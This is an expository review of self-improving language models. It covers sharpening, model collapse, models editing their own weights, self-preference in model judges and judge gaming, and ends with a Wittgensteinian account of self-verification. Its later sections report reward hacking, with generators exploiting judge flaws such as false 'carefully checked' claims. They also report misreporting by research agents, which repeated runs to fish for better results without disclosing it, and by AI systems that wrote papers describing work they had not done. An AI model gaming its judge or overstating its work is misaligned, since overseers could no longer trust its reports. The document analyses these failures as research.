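Mutual information ignores how much computation a problem takes, because it measures what someone with unlimited time could work out. That person could find the best move in every chess position from the rules alone, so by this measure the rules already contain all of chess strategy. A program that starts with the rules and becomes a champion has therefore gained no information about which moves are best. The data processing inequality still holds, but it doesn't limit how much better the program can play.

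AlphaGo Zero's developers supplied the rules and the scoring method at the start, and no other information came in during training. The result of each game followed from the rules and the moves, so an observer with unlimited time to compute would have learned nothing from it. The program had limited time, so it needed the results to correct its estimates. An outside check can therefore help by doing reliable computation as well as by bringing in information. The Python interpreter in Absolute Zero probably helped mostly by doing reliable computation, since a model that knew Python could, given enough time, have traced the programs without running them.

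*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi et al., 2026) proposes a measure of information for observers with limited computation. Wang and colleagues describe *epiplexity* as the information that such an observer can learn from data. By this kind of measure, processing can add information. A model may learn a good deal from a worked solution even if every step follows from facts already in its weights.

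Suppose a model gets 60 per cent of a set of problems right when it answers immediately and 80 per cent when it writes out its working. Training it to give its worked-out answers immediately could bring its immediate accuracy close to 80 per cent with no new data. For another round to help, the improved model must again do better with working than without it. AlphaGo Zero kept meeting this condition because its search usually found stronger moves than its network suggested. A language model's written reasoning is less reliable, and without an outside check, training reinforces its errors along with its discoveries.

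More thinking also doesn't help with facts that don't follow from anything the model knows, such as the score of last night's basketball game. For many questions, reasoning gives only part of the answer. A model might work out from known chemistry that a drug should bind to a certain protein, but someone still has to test whether the drug helps patients.

### Sharpening

A closed loop can also improve a model by sharpening, which makes the model more likely to give the answers it already rates highest. Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed a single round of sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends the analysis to repeated rounds, using the log-probability of a whole answer as the reward.

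In each round, training looks for new probabilities, π, that maximise

average of log πₜ(y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ πₜ)

Here πₜ(y) is the current probability of answer y, and KL measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the current ones. A larger β makes movement cheaper. The best solution multiplies each probability by e raised to the power of β times the reward. Since the reward is log πₜ(y), this multiplies πₜ(y) by πₜ(y) to the power β:

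πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1 + β)

With β = 1, the update squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent to three possible answers. Their squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so the first answer's new probability is 0.25/0.38, or about 66 per cent.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
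| After round 1 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| After round 2 | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
| After round 3 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

The model's accuracy on this question rises from 50 to 98 per cent if A is correct, and falls from 30 to less than 2 per cent if B is correct.

Sharpening raises a model's average accuracy across many questions if its most probable answers are usually right. Suppose a test has 100 questions with these starting probabilities, and A is correct on 70 of them and B on the other 30. The model's average accuracy starts at 44 per cent and rises to 53, 64 and then 69 per cent over three rounds. It can never exceed 70 per cent, the score the model would have got by giving its most probable answer every time. Sharpening can therefore produce a large gain with no outside information, but such gains level off as accuracy approaches this limit.

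The same update can make accuracy rise and then fall. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time on half the questions and 49 per cent of the time on the other half. On each question, it gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time. With repeated updates, the model soon answers the first half correctly almost every time. The second half changes slowly at first because the two answers are almost tied, but the model eventually settles on the wrong one. Average accuracy rises from 54.5 per cent to 69 per cent after three rounds, then falls towards 50 per cent, so measuring only the first three rounds would wrongly suggest that the loop works.

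Sharpening also makes a model less likely to find the right answer in several attempts. When B is correct in the first example, eight independent answers include it 94 per cent of the time at the start, but only 61 per cent of the time after two rounds. Wang and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2024), who observed this pattern in trained models, with single answers improving while outputs became less varied. They also cite Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that even reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mainly sharpens reasoning that the original model could already produce. Training may therefore use the new information from an outside check mostly to choose among answers the model could already produce.

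### Why greater confidence can help

A model may fail to produce the complete answer to which it assigns the highest probability, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose its first token is "A" with a probability of 60 per cent and "B" with 40 per cent. After "A" it is equally likely to write either of two endings, while after "B" it always writes the same one. The most probable answer begins with "B" and has a probability of 40 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for each answer that begins with "A". A program that picks the most probable token at each step will start with "A" and miss the most probable answer.

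A model that picks the most probable token at each step can miss its most probable answer. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* proves that this can happen only when that answer has a probability of at most one half, because above that level each of its tokens is also the most probable next token. Sharpening can therefore let the model write such an answer directly instead of searching for it. This saves computation and requires no new information.

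The paper measures how far a model is from this state by its *policy condition number*, κ, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's favourite answer. κ is at least 1. In the example with three answers, it falls from 2 to 1.52 and then 1.16. It can be very large for long answers. If the favourite answer has 100 tokens and each has a probability of 90 per cent, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

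With a large κ, one round of training may not be enough. The paper proves that for some problems, any method that trains for one round on n samples leaves the model without a clear favourite on a share of prompts that is at least about √(κ₀ log|Π| / n), where κ₀ is the starting value of κ and |Π| is the number of possible models that training could produce. If κ₀ is about as large as n, every such method fails on a substantial share of prompts on these problems.

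### What the proof guarantees

The main theorem in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* covers repeated rounds. It limits the share of prompts on which, after T rounds, the model gives its own favourite answer a probability of no more than 1 − δ. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here c is the lowest probability that the model gives to its most likely answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between its most likely and second most likely answers. The first term in the square brackets stays the same from round to round, while the second, which contains κ₀, shrinks exponentially as T grows. The paper concludes that repeated rounds overcome a poor start, after which only the number of samples and the difficulty of the problem matter.

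The formula supports this conclusion less strongly than it seems to. Since c covers every round, including the start, κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c. The second term is never larger than the first, so more rounds can reduce the total in the brackets by at most half. If a model starts with very little confidence in its most likely answer to some prompt, c is also very small, and that small c stays in the formula however long training continues.

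The theorem also needs several assumptions, including that training can reach the ideal result of each update and that the favourite answer always stays clearly ahead of the runner-up. The paper proves a version for a simplified kind of model and leaves full-scale language models to future work.

The theorem also assumes a β of no more than about 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 samples. The paper's training formula raises each probability to the power 1 + 1/β, which agrees with the objective above only when β = 1. With a β of 0.01, the power is 101, and a single round would make the model practically certain of answer A. The theorem therefore describes much more abrupt sharpening than the example does.

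The theorem counts a prompt as a success when the model is confident in its own favourite answer, whether or not that answer is right. A model that settled on a wrong answer to every question could meet this criterion perfectly. The proof explains why self-rewarding training can be stable, but it explains why models become more accurate only if we also assume that their favourite answers tend to be right.

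### Model collapse

Training a model on its own output can narrow its answers even when no reward favours the most probable ones. Suppose one in every 100 texts in a training set mentions a rare bird, and a model learns this frequency exactly. It then generates 100 texts to train its successor. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the bird (0.99¹⁰⁰). If none does, a successor trained only on those texts will have no information about the bird, and later rounds of the loop cannot recover that information.

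Shumailov and colleagues (2024) described this kind of decline, now called *model collapse*, in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*. A review by Li and colleagues explains that rare patterns appear too seldom in the generated data, while errors reinforce themselves. The effect is strongest when generated data gradually replace real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that developers can limit it by keeping real data in every round. In the example, the original texts would mention the bird in every round, so an unlucky sample could not erase it.

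Adding a judge could slow the collapse or speed it up. A judge that rejects errors stops them from building up, while one that prefers typical answers removes rare answers faster than they would disappear by chance.

Wang and colleagues tracked this narrowing over a 15-round run based on R-Zero, using a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. At several points they had the model write eight solutions to each of 500 problems it had not trained on.

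| | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 8 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of a single solution | 41.6% | 43.0% | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| Problems with at least one right solution in eight | 73.8% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.6% |
| Different correct methods found per problem | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

By the last round, the model had lost both accuracy and variety. Repeated sharpening could produce this, but the run was not a clean test of a closed loop. According to Wang and colleagues' description of the set-up, they checked the solver's answers against the true ones in this run. If so, the model declined even with outside information, so a lack of information can't fully explain the decline. They also cite Jianzhe Lin (2026), who found a similar rise and collapse in reinforcement learning on code, where stopping early recovered part of the lost accuracy.

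### Measuring whether a round adds anything

Wang and colleagues propose a way to tell when a loop has run out of new material. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how much worse it predicts the next round's text than the text it trained on, and call the difference the *learnable information gain*. A gain close to zero means the new round mostly repeats the last one.

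In the 15-round run, this measure reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. In runs of six methods, it fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping each run after two consecutive rounds below that level raised average accuracy from 39.0 per cent to 46.3 per cent. Stopping each run at its best possible round would have added less than one percentage point more. Developers can use this rule without an answer key.

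The measure detects novelty, not information about the task. A small model trained on sensible answers would be bad at predicting the nearly random text that majority-vote training eventually produced, so the measure might have risen just as that loop failed. The measure is probably best at detecting repetition, and developers still need another safeguard against nonsense.

Wang and colleagues also added problems from public mathematics collections after the loop had stopped. They kept only the questions and had the model write and check the answers. Choosing questions similar to those the model got wrong raised its average mathematics score by a further 2.1 points. Outside questions, even without answers, can lead a model to use knowledge that its own questions no longer required.

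### A model that edits its own weights

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, tested a more direct form of self-improvement, in which a model changes its own weights by writing code, without any training. The model, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights, received its answers to practice mathematics problems, already marked right or wrong. It could read its own weights and activations, replace most of the weights, and run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare its answers with and without an edit. The marks came from an answer key, so this loop also used information from outside.

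The model identified failing to finish its answers as its main problem. 80.5 per cent of its answers reached the 4,096-token limit before they were complete, but 96 per cent of those it finished were right. It compared its average activations on 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and treated the difference as a direction, u. It then weakened that direction by 5 per cent in two weight matrices in an early layer, changing each matrix W to W − 0.05uuᵀW. On 490 new problems, with a longer limit, its accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent, which was only just statistically significant.

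Fan and colleagues then changed the procedure and ran eight more sessions. The model submitted an edit in three of them, gaining 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, and withdrew in the other five. The best edit simply added 0.5 to one setting, the time-step bias, in all 48 layers of a certain type.

In the new procedure, the researchers' software tested the finished edit on 256 reserved practice problems, and the model saw the result before deciding whether to submit. This check doesn't explain the rise from 1.1 to 6.6 points, because the model had already written the edit by then. The check could stop a poor edit, as it apparently did in two sessions where it found a gain of just 0.2 points, but it couldn't improve a good one. It was also a rough guide to quality, since it measured the same gain, 2.5 points, for the best edit and the worst of the three submitted edits.

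Other changes could explain more of the difference, and the experiment can't separate the causes. Under the new procedure, the model could compare up to four edits at once, was told to test the parts of an edit separately, worked in a sealed-off workspace and had an extra half hour. The best of eight sessions is also likely to beat the best of the two sessions that Fan and colleagues report under the first procedure.

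Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use rose over the eight sessions and never fell. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Each submitted edit replaced the previous one, but was checked against the original model, not against the edit it replaced. The three edits happened to arrive in order from worst to best, which would occur by chance one time in six.

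Most of the improvement seems to have come from the model finishing more answers. With the best edit, the share of answers cut off at the length limit fell from 33.6 to 26.1 per cent, a drop slightly larger than the gain in accuracy. In some cases the original model had found the right answer early, then repeated the same sentence until it reached the limit. The edit let the model use what it had already worked out, without adding any new mathematics.

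A second experiment shows how much information a model can hold without being able to use it. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of the model with strong random noise. The copy then solved none of 200 problems. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, found the matrix and capped its extreme values, along with some in 19 other matrices. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the original. Capping values only in the damaged matrix raised it to 55 per cent. The new values in the damaged rows had no correlation with the lost ones, so nearly everything the copy needed must have survived elsewhere in its weights. But an intact model did the diagnosis, so this is a weaker example of self-repair than the paper suggests.

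Smaller models from the same family did not improve themselves. The model with 2 billion weights made no edits, and the one with 4 billion withdrew its edits after they reduced its score to zero in its own tests. The model with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on new problems from 47.5 per cent to zero. It had tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, where no edit could lower its score.

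## What goes wrong when a model marks its own work?

A model that marks its own work may favour its outputs because they are its own, which researchers call *self-preference*. It may also make ordinary marking mistakes, which do little harm until training or selection based on its marks fills the outputs with work it overrates. This is *judge gaming*, a form of what researchers call reward hacking. It also affects judges that don't favour their own work, so hiding the author's name does not prevent it.

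### Telling bias from good judgment

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. If its answers are better than another model's nine times out of ten, any accurate judge will choose them that often. A test of self-preference therefore needs an independent judgment of which answer is better.

Suppose a model compares 100 of its answers with another model's. According to an outside check, its own answer is better in 60 cases and worse in 40. It chooses its own in 54 of the 60 and in 16 of the 40, or 70 times in all. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define bias as the difference between how often a judge chooses its own answers and how often it should. This equals the credit it hasn't earned minus the merit it fails to recognise:

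bias = (1 − A) × U − A × (1 − L)

A is the share of cases in which the judge's own answer is better, U is how often the judge chooses its own answer when that answer is worse, and L is how often the judge chooses it when it is better. In the example, the bias is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.10.

Even the 16 undeserved wins don't prove that authorship matters. They come from questions the judge answered badly, so it may know too little to recognise a good answer by anyone. Roytburg and colleagues control for this by replacing the judge's bad answer with a different model's bad answer to the same question. If the judge chooses the replacement over the better answer in 14 of the 40 cases, authorship can explain only two of the 16 wins.

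### How much self-preference survives the control

The best-known early evidence came from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who had models judge summaries of news articles. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more, which suggested that they favoured the summaries because they recognised them.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated this study and three others with their control, using 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the judges' uncertainty on hard questions accounted for 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. In the news summaries, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summary 47 to 49 per cent of the time, but it chose other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this result depends on another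 model's judgment.

Some self-preference remained. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights chose its own wrong answers 62 per cent of the time, 19 percentage points more often than it chose others' wrong answers. The bias tended to be greater in larger models. But a strong model gets few questions wrong, and the 62 per cent figure comes from only 50 such questions.

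### Marking against a list of criteria

A judge might have less room to favour itself if it had to answer narrow questions, such as whether a text contains any commas. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 models on IFEval, which checks whether a text follows instructions, and LiveCodeBench, which runs tests on programs. A program can settle every question in both benchmarks. The researchers measured how often a judge passed a criterion that the output had failed, then divided the judge's rate for its own outputs by its rate for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

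On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two significantly. On the programming problems, eight judges were significantly more lenient with their own work. Six of them had ratios between 1.2 and 2.2, while GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 6 and GPT-5 a ratio of 20. GPT-5's verdicts were 97 per cent correct overall, so its ratio is probably that of an uncommon error to a very rare one.

Pombal and colleagues checked whether strong models simply make mistakes that are harder to spot. When they compared programs about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15, although GPT-oss-120B's fell to about 1 for the hardest programs. This control is looser than comparing bad answers to the same question, but it makes difficulty less likely to explain all of GPT-5's leniency.

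They also tested the judges on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with partly subjective grading criteria. The reference was a majority vote of five models. After allowing for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model gave itself 10.9 too many. Two Llama models scored themselves more strictly than they scored others.

Judges favoured their own outputs much less when they marked separate criteria than when they chose between two outputs. But marking separate criteria wasn't clearly better than giving each output a single score.

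### The effect of an authorship label

Ordinary text makes it hard to separate authorship from style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by having models choose instead of write. Each of ten models repeatedly picked 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 sentences. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence, without knowing which model had made them.

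Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, an average gap of 0.18 points remained. That gap disappeared when they excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. Hiding the author therefore did not remove the apparent bias, because part of it came from poor judges and real differences in quality.

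In a second experiment, each judge received pairs of selections, one its own and one another model's, that it had previously scored about equally. The researchers labelled each selection either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, whichever model had made them. Most judges raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's, but GPT-5.5 did only the latter.

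The label had a smaller and less consistent effect on research proposals, which the judges scored out of 10. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. This only loosely resembles the self-correction blind spot, in which models overlook errors in their own replies, but both results suggest that a model's verdict can depend on the apparent source of the work.

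### Reducing self-preference

Withholding the label is easy and removes the 0.43-point difference in the story experiment. It may work less well on essays or code, where a model's style can reveal the author.

A judge that is a different model from the one being marked can't favour its own work, but it can still favour related models. On HealthBench, the smallest Gemma judge gave the next larger Gemma model 8.5 extra points. Pombal and colleagues also tried a panel of five judges from different families on IFEval. The panel's majority verdicts were at least as accurate as its members' verdicts and less biased, though some bias remained.

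Judges can also score qualities such as accuracy and clarity one at a time before reaching an overall verdict. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that this reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5 per cent. They measured self-preference on pairs of answers that they treated as equally good because the answers' scores, averaged across two other models, differed by no more than 0.25 points out of 10. But those two models' scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points, so some of the pairs were probably unequal.

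The harm from self-preference depends on how the scores are used. A judge that adds half a point to everything it wrote will distort a ranking of different models. In self-rewarding training, however, the judge scores only its own answers. If they all receive the same bonus, subtracting the group's average score removes it, and the training is unaffected. Self-preference can still harm training if some answers receive a larger bonus than others, or if every answer scoring above a fixed mark passes. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up judge gaming but have not tested this.

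### How selection finds a judge's weak spot

Suppose a generator writes 100 answers, of which 60 are right and 39 contain ordinary mistakes. The last one is wrong but includes a statement that it was carefully checked, and the judge accepts any answer with that statement. The judge also accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 10 per cent of the ordinary wrong ones, so on average it judges about 89 of the 100 correctly.

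Suppose each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by the rate at which the judge accepts it, then rescales the shares so they add up to 100 per cent.

| Rounds of training | Right answers | Wrong answers with the false claim | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1% | 59% |
| 3 | 98% | 2% | 90% |
| 20 | 88% | 12% | 91% |
| 40 | 47% | 53% | 95% |
| 60 | 10% | 90% | 99% |

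At first the judge is very useful, because it removes the ordinary mistakes. After that, the judge accepts every answer with the false claim but only 90 per cent of the right ones, and training has no other difference to act on. The judge never changes, and its approval keeps rising while the work gets worse. Majority-vote training collapsed in much the same way, and an early, related case was the Eurisko rule that credited itself with other rules' discoveries.

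A flaw in the judge does no harm if the generator never exploits it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), researchers built a judge that accepted any mathematical answer not set in a box. In one run, the generator began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 unboxed answers. In another run, where the researchers had not primed the generator to write unboxed answers, only 5 of its 76,800 answers were unboxed, and it never learned to exploit the flaw.

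### How quickly training fools a judge

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K's math word problems, with a language model's approval as the only reward. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Across the 12 combinations of trained model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points, and in several it fell sharply. The judges' approval of the same answers rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it.

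The table shows results for the smaller generator, which has half a billion weights. Wang set each judge's pass mark so that it initially accepted 80 per cent of correct answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Accuracy on new problems, before training | Accuracy on new problems, step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
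| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 33% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 33% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 43% | 99% | 33% | 2% |

The case closest to self-evaluation used two versions of the same 1.5-billion-weight model, one to generate answers and one to judge them. The judge's approval of answers to new problems rose from 78 to 99 per cent, while the accuracy of those answers fell from 61 to 43 per cent.

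The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake in them. In one, the model correctly worked out that three boys drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge scored this solution 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it.

The training answers became more accurate in 11 of the 12 combinations, so a developer who watched only those answers could easily have seen progress. Wang examined four of these combinations and found that the rise came mostly from sharpening. One generator's accuracy rose 23 points when its answers were sampled randomly, but only 3.5 points when it always chose the most probable next token, and the smaller rise could have been chance.

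To test whether the judges caused the lack of improvement, Wang repeated the training with correct answers as the reward. The larger generator gained 5.4 points on new problems. The smaller one showed no clear gain, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges, although the steep falls under the weaker judges probably can.

Wang's results don't support the theory that a judge takes longer to fool when it is further ahead of its generator in ability. By Wang's measure, the 3-billion-weight judge was further ahead of the smaller generator than the 7-billion-weight judge was of the larger one, yet it was fooled after roughly 26 training steps instead of 90. How deeply a judge was eventually fooled depended more on how well it could initially tell right answers from wrong ones (a correlation of −0.69). But Wang acknowledges that 12 combinations of small models are too few to separate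 the two explanations.

### Gaming without changing the weights

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares gaming through training, selection and changes to a prompt. All three favour whatever the judge overrates, but they differ in how much they can change a model's behaviour.

Selection can only choose among answers the generator has already written, so the judge's rare errors matter more when there are more candidates. In the earlier example, one answer in 100 makes the false claim. If the judge gives such answers its highest score, selecting the best of 8 candidates returns one about 8 per cent of the time, rising to about 63 per cent with 100 candidates.

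Wahi cites a limit on how far selection can move the distribution of answers. Measured by KL, the distance used in the theory of sharpening, choosing the best of n answers moves it by at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

Selecting from 100 answers can move outputs up to about 3.6 from the model's normal behaviour. In two of Wang's runs, the larger generator had moved between 13.5 and 15.8 by the time the 7-billion-weight Qwen judge was accepting 30 per cent of the wrong answers it would once have rejected. Selection would need about two million candidates per question to reach even the lower figure. But Wahi points out that distance is an unreliable guide to danger, because a serious flaw may lie close to the model's normal behaviour.

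Revising a draft can also raise a judge's score without making the draft better. Wahi cites Pan and colleagues (2024), who found that when a model refined its own work over several rounds, its scores for its drafts rose but human scores did not. The harm is limited to the task the model is working on.

A change to a saved prompt affects every later task. In one commercial system that Wahi describes, a new prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge approved from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by using the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. Developers can read a prompt and restore the old version, which is much harder with a change spread over billions of weights. They still need to test each edit, because even a short, harmless-looking one can have large effects.

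### Guarding against gaming

A better judge helps a great deal, but using one from a different model family may not. In Wang's experiments, the judge that best resisted gaming by a Qwen generator was also a Qwen model. Judges of similar size from two other families accepted far more wrong answers. Choosing a judge from another company is still a sensible precaution against favouritism, but it may not protect against gaming.

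Rubrics have a similar limit. They can make a judge's errors rarer and easier to trace, but a model in training can still learn to exploit any criterion the judge misapplies, as one did in Simonds and colleagues' number puzzles.

Hidden tests reveal gaming because they measure the work separately from the judge's score. Wang used 200 new problems this way and found that accuracy fell while approval rose. The tests have to stay out of training. Developers who try many versions of a model and keep the one that does best on the hidden tests are selecting for those tests too, so they need new ones for the final measurement.

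Where no automatic test exists, people can periodically mark a sample of the current outputs. None of these experiments measured how much this helps, but the example with the false claim gives some idea. In a sample of 20 accepted answers, people would find about two wrong ones before training, three after 20 rounds and 11 after 40. Finding 11 would be an obvious warning, but the rise from two to three could easily be chance, so a small sample can catch a collapse but may miss its beginning. The labels also have to be right. Wahi describes an incident in which corrupted labels led an automatic process to remove correct rules from a prompt.

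### When self-assessment replaces oversight

AI companies now do some of their research with agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent's final report is partly an assessment of its own work, and a busy supervisor may read only the report.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of such agents by the research organisation Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch compared their results with a published human method that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after allowing for its slower training.

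Both agents overstated what they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets random variation make a useless method look good. If the results of such runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol didn't mention its own repeats in its report.

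The agents had therefore recognised the problem with their evidence, so a more accurate judge alone would not have fixed their reports. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. In any case, Epoch's staff had to check each result themselves.

In a Carnegie Mellon University test reported by Inc. Russia, nine AI systems each wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems, and one of them, GPT-6 Astra, marked all 135 papers. About 114 failed its check for research integrity, mostly because they described work that the systems had not done. Of the 21 that passed, 11 were GPT-6 Astra's own, and it also took first place overall. It may well have been the best system, but scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time. The result would be much more convincing if another judge had marked the same papers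 without knowing who wrote them.

The same question arises when companies measure their own progress. Anthropic's index of automated research, from September 2026, relied on ratings by the company's own models. Those ratings may be fair, but a rise in such an index could mean that models are doing more of the research or that newer models give them more credit for it. People could help settle this by rating a sample of work from each period without knowing when it was done. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of such tasks without human help, up from 23 per cent in March 2026. It also warned that seemingly finished work can need substantial correction.

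Outside reviewers have been harsher. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both. Two papers are a small sample, but the reviewers had worked on the same questions themselves.

Reviewers also need access to the work behind a report. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* covers an experiment in which 936 agents published 936 studies and criticised one another's work. When reviewers saw only the text, agents often exaggerated findings that showed no effect and overlooked errors in their code. Running the code on the data revealed flaws that the AI reviewers had missed.

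## What makes a system's verdict on itself right or wrong?

A verdict can be right or wrong only if something other than the verdict determines which it is. The AI reviewers that overlooked flaws in code were wrong because of how the code behaved. If nothing could count as a mistake, a high mark would be just another output rather than a judgment. Philosophers disagree about what makes error possible, and their answers have different consequences for machines.

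### A diary with no wrong entries

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary about a sensation that he can't define in words and that has no outward signs. He writes "S" on each day he has it. To give "S" a meaning, he concentrates on the sensation as he writes.

For this to work, he has to remember the connection correctly later. But when he has a sensation the next week and wonders whether it is S again, he can consult only his impression that it is. So no entry can be mistaken, since "whatever is going to seem right to me is right". Wittgenstein concludes that we can't talk about "right" here (§258).

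The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* warns that every reading of this argument is controversial, and Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, maintains that the argument in §258 cannot be cogent. Some critics took it as a worry about unreliable memory and replied that the same worry would undermine public language too. On a stronger reading, the diarist never set up a standard, so there is nothing for him to remember correctly.

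A language model is not quite in the position of someone with a private language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a private language is more than a secret code, because other people could in principle decipher a code. Researchers can read every number inside a model, and its words come from a language that people share. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) therefore treats the private language argument as preparatory and says that it does not by itself refute language models. The part of the argument that carries over to machines is the requirement that something can seem right without being right.

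The judge that had to infer what a user wanted, and grew stricter until it rejected nearly everything, came close to failing this requirement. Wittgenstein contrasts looking at a clock to see the time with moving its hand until the position seems right (§266). Each round of the judge's training was like moving the hand, because it changed the judge's standard without comparing its verdicts with what the users wanted. The verdicts could still be wrong, since the users presumably wanted something definite.

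A private sign can also acquire a public use. Suppose the diarist discovers that his blood pressure rises whenever he writes "S" (§270). He can now announce a rise without an instrument, and an instrument can show that he is wrong. It no longer matters whether he has identified the sensation correctly. A model's confidence score can acquire a use in the same way once someone has tested its calibration. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) similarly argues that when artificial agents invent signals for their own states, the test of a signal is whether the agent that receives it acts accurately.

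### Several copies of the newspaper

In another example, someone tries to check his memory of a train's departure time by picturing the timetable (§265). Wittgenstein objects that the picture can confirm the memory only if it can itself be tested. Otherwise, the person is like someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that its report is true. Wittgenstein writes that justification "consists in appealing to something independent".

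A model that checks an answer by asking itself again is partly like Wittgenstein's man who buys several copies of the same morning paper to assure himself that what it says is true. Wittgenstein was writing about memory, so the comparison extends his example.

A model can repeat a learned misconception in every answer because all its answers come from the same weights. Similarly, all copies of a newspaper come from the same press, so they agree whether or not the event they report happened. Agreement among a model's answers therefore shows a developer what the model tends to say, not whether it is true.

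The comparison fails for random errors because sampled answers, unlike copies of a newspaper, vary. Asking again therefore helps with random errors, as the gains from majority voting showed, but not with a mistake that the model makes every time.

The comparison with buying another copy of the newspaper also fails when checking involves different work from answering. A model that has named 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051 can multiply them, which is more like adding up a column of figures in the newspaper. A written multiplication is a real multiplication, whoever does it, whereas imagining load tests on the material for a bridge does not test the material (§267). When a model predicts what a program will output, it may have traced every step, which is a calculation, or guessed from similar programs, which is closer to the imagined test.

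The diarist has no standard to consult. The man with the newspapers has one, since the report is either true or false and he could find out which, but he doesn't use it. Most models that judge their own answers to factual or mathematical questions also fail to use a standard that is available.

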